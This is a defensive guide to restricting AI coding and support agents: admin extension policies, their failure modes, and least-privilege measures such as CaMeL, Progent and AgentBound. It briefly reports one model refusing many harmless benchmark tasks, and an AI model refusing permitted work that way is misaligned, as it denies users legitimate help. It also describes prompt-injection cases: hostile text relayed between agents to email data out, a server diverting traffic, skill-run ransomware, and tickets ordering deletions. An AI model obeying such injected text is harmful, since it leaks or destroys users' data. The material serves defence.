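Administrators can block copied skills with `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`. According to Anthropic, locking skills with this setting stops Claude Code from loading skills in users' folders and repositories, and skills synced from the user's claude.ai account. Claude Code still loads its built-in skills, skills from installed plugins, and skills in a folder that the administrator controls. The same setting can lock hooks, subagents and MCP servers. The administrator also needs `strictKnownMarketplaces`, because otherwise a user could put a blocked skill in a plugin and install it from their own marketplace.

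At the shop, this lock would disable any copies of the reviews plugin's reporting skill that staff had saved in their own folders. But it would also disable skills staff wrote themselves, perhaps to format a weekly report, until someone published them in the company marketplace. An organisation where many people write small skills may find the lock too restrictive outside its most sensitive teams.

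Since version 2.1.331 of Claude Code, MCP servers can also supply skills. On Team and Enterprise plans, this feature is off by default for people who sign in with a claude.ai account. Anthropic doesn't scan these skills, so it advises turning the feature on only if the organisation trusts the servers its members add. Skills from claude.ai connectors have a separate switch in the organisation's settings, and they load even when the administrator has locked skills.

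No installation rule can stop someone from pasting a skill's text into the conversation. Limits on the agent's tools still apply in that case.

### How other products compare

GitHub Copilot uses the same names as Claude Code for several of these settings. On 25 June, GitHub (2026) announced a public preview of `strictKnownMarketplaces` for Copilot CLI and the VS Code editor. An approved marketplace can still contain a harmful plugin, so GitHub's claim that the setting removes the risk of users installing untrusted plugins is too strong.

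Allowlists and denylists for MCP servers followed on 6 August, as a finished feature. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) describes the same three ways of matching and gives the same warning about names. But if several layers of a Copilot policy apply, a server has to pass all of them, so an extra list can only narrow the choice. In Claude Code, an extra allowlist widens the choice unless the administrator has locked it. Copilot administrators can still mark the lists as overridable, which lets teams define their own on top of the company's baseline.

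When Copilot can't read or verify a configuration, it blocks the server. If Qoder, another coding assistant, can't fetch the latest policy, it uses the last valid one. If it has none, it blocks every MCP server except its own built-in ones, according to Qoder. Qoder is stricter than Claude Code about the organisation's own servers, which have to match an allowlist rule even if an administrator deployed them.

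Both products enforce their rules only in certain programs. In August, GitHub's MCP lists covered the Copilot app, Copilot CLI and VS Code, so they did not apply to developers using Copilot in other editors. Older versions of Qoder do not enforce the organisation's rules.

OpenAI's Codex has an administrator's file called `requirements.toml`. The security vendor PromptArmor covers it and Claude's equivalent in *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. A rule for Codex may not cover apps that people connect in ChatGPT, just as Anthropic's rules for Claude Code don't cover every claude.ai connector. For each OpenAI product, the administrator should check how a rule identifies a server and what happens when the policy can't load, and then test the rule by trying to add an extension that isn't on the allowlist.

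### How an installation policy fails

If users can widen the administrator's allowlist, a server missing from that list will load, and the user's or project's settings will contain a matching entry. Setting `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` prevents this only if the managed settings also contain an allowlist. Without one, Claude Code normally loads every server that passes the denylist.

An unapproved connector may also arrive by a route that the policy doesn't cover. In that case it appears in one product while the terminal looks correct. Anthropic applies different rules depending on where a session runs:

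- Connectors in Claude's desktop app follow the organisation's settings on claude.ai.
- Cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines follow settings from the claude.ai admin console.
- Cowork sessions on the user's computer normally follow the policy on that computer and never fetch Claude Code's settings from the admin console.
- Claude Tag has admin settings of its own.

A company that uses all four has to set its rules in several places. Managed settings for Claude Code don't affect other companies' agents, and a user with administrator rights on their own machine can edit the local policy.

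Sometimes the settings don't load at all, because Claude Code by default takes most of its policy from one source and ignores the others without a warning. Settings from the admin console take priority over device management policies, which take priority over a file on the machine. Suppose the shop puts its marketplace list in a file, and a colleague later turns on usage logging in the admin console. That one setting can make Claude Code ignore the file, so staff could add any marketplace again. The shop can avoid this by keeping its whole policy in one place or by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge`.

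A broken settings file is easier to notice, because Claude Code refuses to start and names the file. But if the file's permissions prevent Claude Code from reading it, and no other managed source supplies a policy, sessions start without the policy. Smaller mistakes can be just as hard to notice. Before version 2.1.277, one invalid entry in `strictKnownMarketplaces` made Claude Code drop the entire list.

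New versions can also change what a rule covers. Before version 2.1.259, servers in `managed-mcp.json` had to pass the allowlist, so some administrators may have used it to block a few of them. After the update, most of those blocked servers would start loading without notice. Anthropic recommends adding them to the denylist before users upgrade.

Since version 2.1.223, Claude Code has accepted wildcard denylist entries that cover all of a GitHub owner's marketplaces. Earlier versions treat the wildcard as literal text, so these entries block nothing. An administrator can set a minimum version, which stops older copies from starting but doesn't end sessions that are already open.

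Finally, a policy that works as intended can still lead people to work around it. When a user tries to add a forbidden server, Claude Code shows a message that the organisation's policy doesn't allow it. When a new rule blocks a server that the user already had, the server just disappears from the list. The user may assume that something is broken, try to reinstall it, and then connect the same service to a personal account or another agent, where the company has no logs. One sign of this is that calls to a server stop in Claude Code's logs while traffic to the service continues. Administrators should tell people in advance which servers will stop working, why, and how to request an exception.

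### Two checks that a policy is active

An administrator can test a fixed set of extensions on any managed computer with two commands. An allowlist needs the same test, but the error message is different.

The first command, `claude mcp list`, should show only the servers that the policy permits. If it still shows forbidden servers that a user added, Claude Code probably isn't reading the policy.

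The second tries to add a server that the policy should reject:

`claude mcp add --transport http test https://example.com/mcp`

The address doesn't need to belong to a real server, because Claude Code checks the policy before it contacts anything. With a fixed set, the command should fail with a message that the organisation's configuration has exclusive control over MCP servers. With an allowlist, it should fail with a message that policy doesn't allow the server. If the command succeeds, the policy isn't working, and the administrator should remove the test entry.

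When either check fails, `/status` in Claude Code shows which source supplied the settings and, in recent versions, which sources were skipped. `claude doctor` lists entries that Claude Code dropped as invalid. Neither check covers plugins or the desktop app, so the administrator should also try to add an unlisted marketplace and look at which connectors the app offers. All of these tests take a few minutes and are worth repeating after each Claude Code update.

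## Restricting what an enabled tool can do

An installation policy limits which extensions an agent may load, but an approved extension can still do far more than its job requires. The online shop's storage connector could pass every allowlist check and still have permission to delete any file on the company drive. The remedy is least privilege, the security principle of giving each person or program only the access its task requires.

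### Functions, permissions and autonomy

OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, defines "excessive agency" in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as the weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. The definition applies whatever made the model go wrong, so it covers mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP traces the problem to three causes, and the shop has all of them.

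Excessive functionality means that the agent has tools it doesn't need. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may choose a connector that can also delete them, or may forget to remove an extension after a trial. The shop's `delete_file`, which nobody has called in 90 days, is an example. Excessive permissions means that a tool's credentials allow more than the tool needs. `search_files` only searches, but it uses an account that can also edit and delete. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a serious step, such as calling `send_email`, without anyone checking it.

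OWASP illustrates the three causes with an email assistant much like Meta's Email-Bot. The developer could protect it by choosing an extension that has no send function, connecting with a read-only scope, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. The read-only scope still works if the extension has a bug, but requiring the user to press "send" only helps if they read the message first.

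Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. OWASP (2026) says this edition compares experts' judgement with thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity says the experts' judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells protection against this risk, but a much wider group produced the ranking.

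The table lists five measures, from the hardest to the softest. A hard measure works whatever the model writes.

| Measure | What enforces it | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow credentials | The service that the tool connects to | Harmful use of whatever the credential permits |
| File and network isolation | The operating system and the network | Data sent to permitted addresses, and anything a remote server does |
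| Separate agents | The software that passes data between them | Hostile text that one agent gives another as an instruction |
| Rules that tighten during a session | The agent's software | Calls that the rules permit, and hostile text that nobody marked as untrusted |
| Human approval | A person's attention | Anything that person approves by mistake |

### Narrow credentials

A read-only database role stops an agent from changing records, but it may still let the agent read too much. In an OWASP example, an agent that recommends products to customers needs to read only the products table. If its database account is limited to reading that table, a request for the customer list will fail.

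What a tool can do also depends on whose credential it uses. OWASP warns against tools that work for individual users but connect through one powerful account. The shop's customer server does this. It uses one service account for all the support staff, and that account can read and edit every customer's record. A temporary worker who should see only a few customers could ask the agent for anyone's address. The shop could fix this by having the server check who is asking and apply that person's permissions.

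The shop could also replace the service account with two narrower ones. `search_customers` would get an account that can only read, and `update_customer` would get one that can edit contact details but not, say, refunds. A bug in the search tool then couldn't change a record. Setting this up would take the IT team some time, but support staff probably wouldn't notice.

A credential permits the same calls whatever their purpose. An account that lets the agent look up one customer's order also lets it look up a thousand others. Similarly, an agent that answers customers needs permission to send replies, and an attacker can misuse that permission.

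### File and network isolation

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where the operating system limits which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. A sandbox can stop a tool from sending data out, which a label can't do.

Whether a skill runs in a sandbox depends on the product. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional file and network isolation. They also argue that nobody can tell whether a sandbox is adequate, because the skill's author doesn't have to declare what the skill needs. An administrator therefore has to guess which limits are tight enough to give useful protection without breaking the skill.

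*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system that restricts what MCP servers can access. It borrows the idea from Android, where each app comes with a list of the permissions it needs. Each server has a similar list of files, network addresses and secrets, and AgentBound runs the server in an isolated environment where it can use only what is on the list. The server's code doesn't need to change. In one example, a malicious maps server's code secretly switches from Google's address to an attacker's. If the list permitted only Google's address, the connection to the attacker's address would fail.

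The researchers automatically generated permission lists from source code, using a collection of 296 popular MCP servers. They sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% to be correct without changes. In tests with several malicious servers, AgentBound blocked most of the threats. It added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which no user would notice.

Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop a server from misusing permissions it legitimately has. An email server has to reach the email company, so AgentBound wouldn't stop it from forwarding a user's inbox. It probably wouldn't have stopped the ContextCrush leak either, because the files left through GitHub, a site most coding agents need.

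Isolation on the user's computer also doesn't confine a remote server. The shop's agent has no shell, and six of its nine tools come from remote connectors, so a sandbox could confine at most the customer server and the reviews plugin. Isolation would help the shop's developers much more, because coding agents run commands on the developers' machines.

### Separate agents for untrusted text and private data

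An organisation can break up the lethal trifecta by giving untrusted content and private data to different agents. The shop could move `read_reviews` to a reporting agent without access to customer data. The support agent would then have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible paths for a data leak, down from 24. Tickets are harder to move because the same message can contain a customer's private details and an attacker's instructions.

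Willison proposed a design for such cases in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model processes that text and has no tools. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, implements this design. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes a case study of how CaMeL's parts fit together.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email Anna a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and emails her the result. It writes this program before any model opens the notes, so a hostile line in them can't add a second email. CaMeL's software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the organisation's policies before every tool call. Hostile text can still corrupt the data, so if the program takes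 Anna's address from the notes, an attacker could substitute another one. A policy could stop that email by refusing to send private data to anyone without permission to read it.

Researchers often test such systems on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. It had 70 tools, 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack goals when it came out. The *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* case study reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

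*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger downside. The researchers adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialists, each protected by CaMeL. They turned off the data policies and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL, so the test did not come from a rival team.

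| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

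With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped almost all the attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks. With GPT-5.5, no attacks succeeded even without CaMeL, and adding it made the agent fail 13 of the 84 tasks it had completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the 0.0% attack success rate may only reflect the attacks in this benchmark, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in a large competition. Claude Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

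Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to write its program before seeing any data. For example, if the meeting notes show that the summary should go to a second person, an ordinary agent can add a step, but CaMeL can't. Some failures were also hard to spot. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the main program continued as normal.

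### How hostile text gets from one agent to another

The few attacks that still succeeded show how splitting agents can fail. In one demonstration, a user asked the main agent to summarize job applicants from a database and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction. Neither the database agent nor the main agent showed this text to its planning model, but the main agent pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

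Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, and the software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. None of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded after this change, but GPT-5.5 completed seven fewer tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 13 fewer.

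The researchers describe the extra loss in performance as modest, partly because it averaged only 3.2 percentage points on a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance. But the effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points, while two of the other models did slightly better with the change. An organisation would have to measure the effect with its own model and tasks.

CaMeL's data tracking is also imperfect. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby and colleagues that the software can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it, and accept that their own version has the same weakness.

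The shop can apply CaMeL's main lesson without installing it. A model with no tools could read each ticket and return only a category from a fixed list and a correctly formatted order number. The agent with access to customer records would then receive "late delivery, order 4417", not the customer's own words. A hostile customer could still cause the first model to choose the wrong category, but couldn't use the category to send the agent instructions. The agent would lose details that don't fit the list, so a person would need to handle unusual tickets.

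### Rules that tighten during a session

A simpler option than building separate agents is to restrict a single agent only after it reads something untrusted. The agent's software marks the session as soon as a tool returns outside text, then either blocks every tool that could send data out or asks the user to approve each call. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed this rule. The blog also suggests a similar rule that blocks outside tools once a session has accessed private data.

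For example, an employee might have an agent email several colleagues and then read a supplier's web page. The agent could send those emails without approval, but after opening the page it would need approval for each new one. The model can't override this restriction, because ordinary software enforces it. However, the rule works only if someone has marked the right tools as sources of untrusted text, including any that read saved notes.

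The shop's support agent would gain little from this rule, because nearly every session starts with a customer's ticket and the restriction would apply from the first call. The shop might as well make the restriction permanent. The rule is more useful for an office assistant that spends most of its sessions on internal documents.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that limits an agent's tool calls for each task. A language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the agent may make, including the permitted inputs. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list and blocks any that don't match.

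In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's inbox to be sent on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the list of allowed calls narrows to messages to that name. If a hostile email then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the call fails because `send_email` isn't on the list.

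The model that revises the list also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker can try to influence it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that uses logic to check whether the new list permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, someone has to approve the change; otherwise the change takes effect automatically.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The first list, without later changes, reduced the share on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

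These results look much better than CaMeL's in the 2026 test, but the two studies used different models and different versions of AgentDojo. Progent's agent can also change its plan based on what it reads, which CaMeL's can't. Progent may help less with newer models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

AgentDojo also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives one example, where the agent had to pay a bill but the hostile text had replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could have completed the task, however good its defence. This makes completion rates under attack less reliable, but doesn't affect tests without attacks.

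*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and because hostile text could cause an update that relaxes those rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if somebody rejects the bad changes. Progent also checks only tool calls, so hostile text can still distort what the agent tells its user, for example by getting the agent to recommend an attacker's product.

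Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, which requires no changes to the agent. But calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy, so a built-in shell would remain unrestricted.

### Human approval

Requiring a person's approval is the easiest measure to add but the least reliable. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every change to Progent's list, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first list and every later expansion, none succeeded. The difference is small because the rules had already blocked most attacks. An agent with no other defence would depend entirely on the reviewer, and an employee who has already answered dozens of prompts that day may not read as carefully as a reviewer in an experiment.

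The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes. An approval can also cover more than the user realises. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a skill to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without another prompt. The approval prompt didn't list those actions, so reading it carefully would not have revealed them.

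A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If two of an agent's 1,000 approval prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.8% of them, and someone who always clicked "yes" would accept 100%. A better test is to include some harmless fakes that reviewers should reject, such as drafts to a wrong address, and count how many they catch.

Approval should work better when people see few prompts and each one matters. Only 6% of the changes to Progent's lists on AgentDojo needed approval, because the solver handled the rest. OWASP reserves approval for high-impact actions. It recommends building the check into the tool that performs the action, such as one that publishes social media posts, so that the agent can't publish without approval.

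The approval screen should show exactly what the software is about to do. For an email, that means the recipient, the full text and any attachments. A summary written by the model isn't enough, because hostile text that influenced the email could also influence the summary.

### The nine tools with tighter limits

All 24 paths by which the shop's support agent could leak data end in `send_email` or `reply_to_ticket`, so the shop can reduce their number by changing only those two tools.

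The shop could first make `send_email` draft-only. The agent would save each email in the mailbox, and an employee would read it and send it. The best way to enforce this is a credential that can create drafts but not send them. If the email company offers only one permission for both, the shop would have to remove the sending function from the connector and trust the connector's code. Drafts should also be plain text, because an image in a draft could send data out as soon as someone opens the draft.

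The shop could then require approval for every `reply_to_ticket` call:

| Set-up | Paths without a human check | Work lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original nine tools | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | None |
| `send_email` creates drafts only | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | Staff have to send each email |
| Approval for `reply_to_ticket` as well | 4 × 3 × 0 = 0 | Staff also have to check each reply, and customers get no answers overnight |

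A leak is still possible despite the zero, since a tired employee could approve a reply that contains another customer's address. But the zero doesn't depend on the shop having identified every source of untrusted text. If hostile instructions arrive in a customer record that nobody thought to mark as untrusted, a person still has to approve the data before it leaves.

The second change takes much more staff time than the first. If the shop sends 200 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, staff will spend 100 minutes a day on approvals. They may also start approving replies without reading them. The shop could let the agent send a few fixed replies without approval, such as "Your order has left our warehouse", because the agent can't add private data to a fixed text. Staff would then check only the replies the agent writes.

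Neither change limits `update_customer` or `delete_file`. An attacker could still submit a ticket instructing the agent to delete files anywhere on the company drive, or to change another customer's delivery address so that the next parcel goes to the attacker. The model could also do either by mistake.

The shop can deal with `delete_file` by blocking it and narrowing the storage credential, as suggested earlier, but staff could then no longer search the whole drive through the agent.

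`update_customer` is harder to restrict because the support staff need it every day. The customer server could allow changes only to the record of the customer who opened the ticket, and require approval for a new delivery or email address. Staff could still correct a phone number without approval. If customers can see their own records online, approval should be required for every field they can see, because `update_customer` would otherwise bring back 12 paths that have no human check.

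The shop should also save the old values of any record the agent changes and limit how many records it can change each day. OWASP says such limits don't prevent excessive agency but do reduce the damage. With a limit of 50 records a day, an agent that made bad changes all weekend could spoil at most 100 records before anyone noticed on Monday, and staff could restore those from the saved values in a morning.
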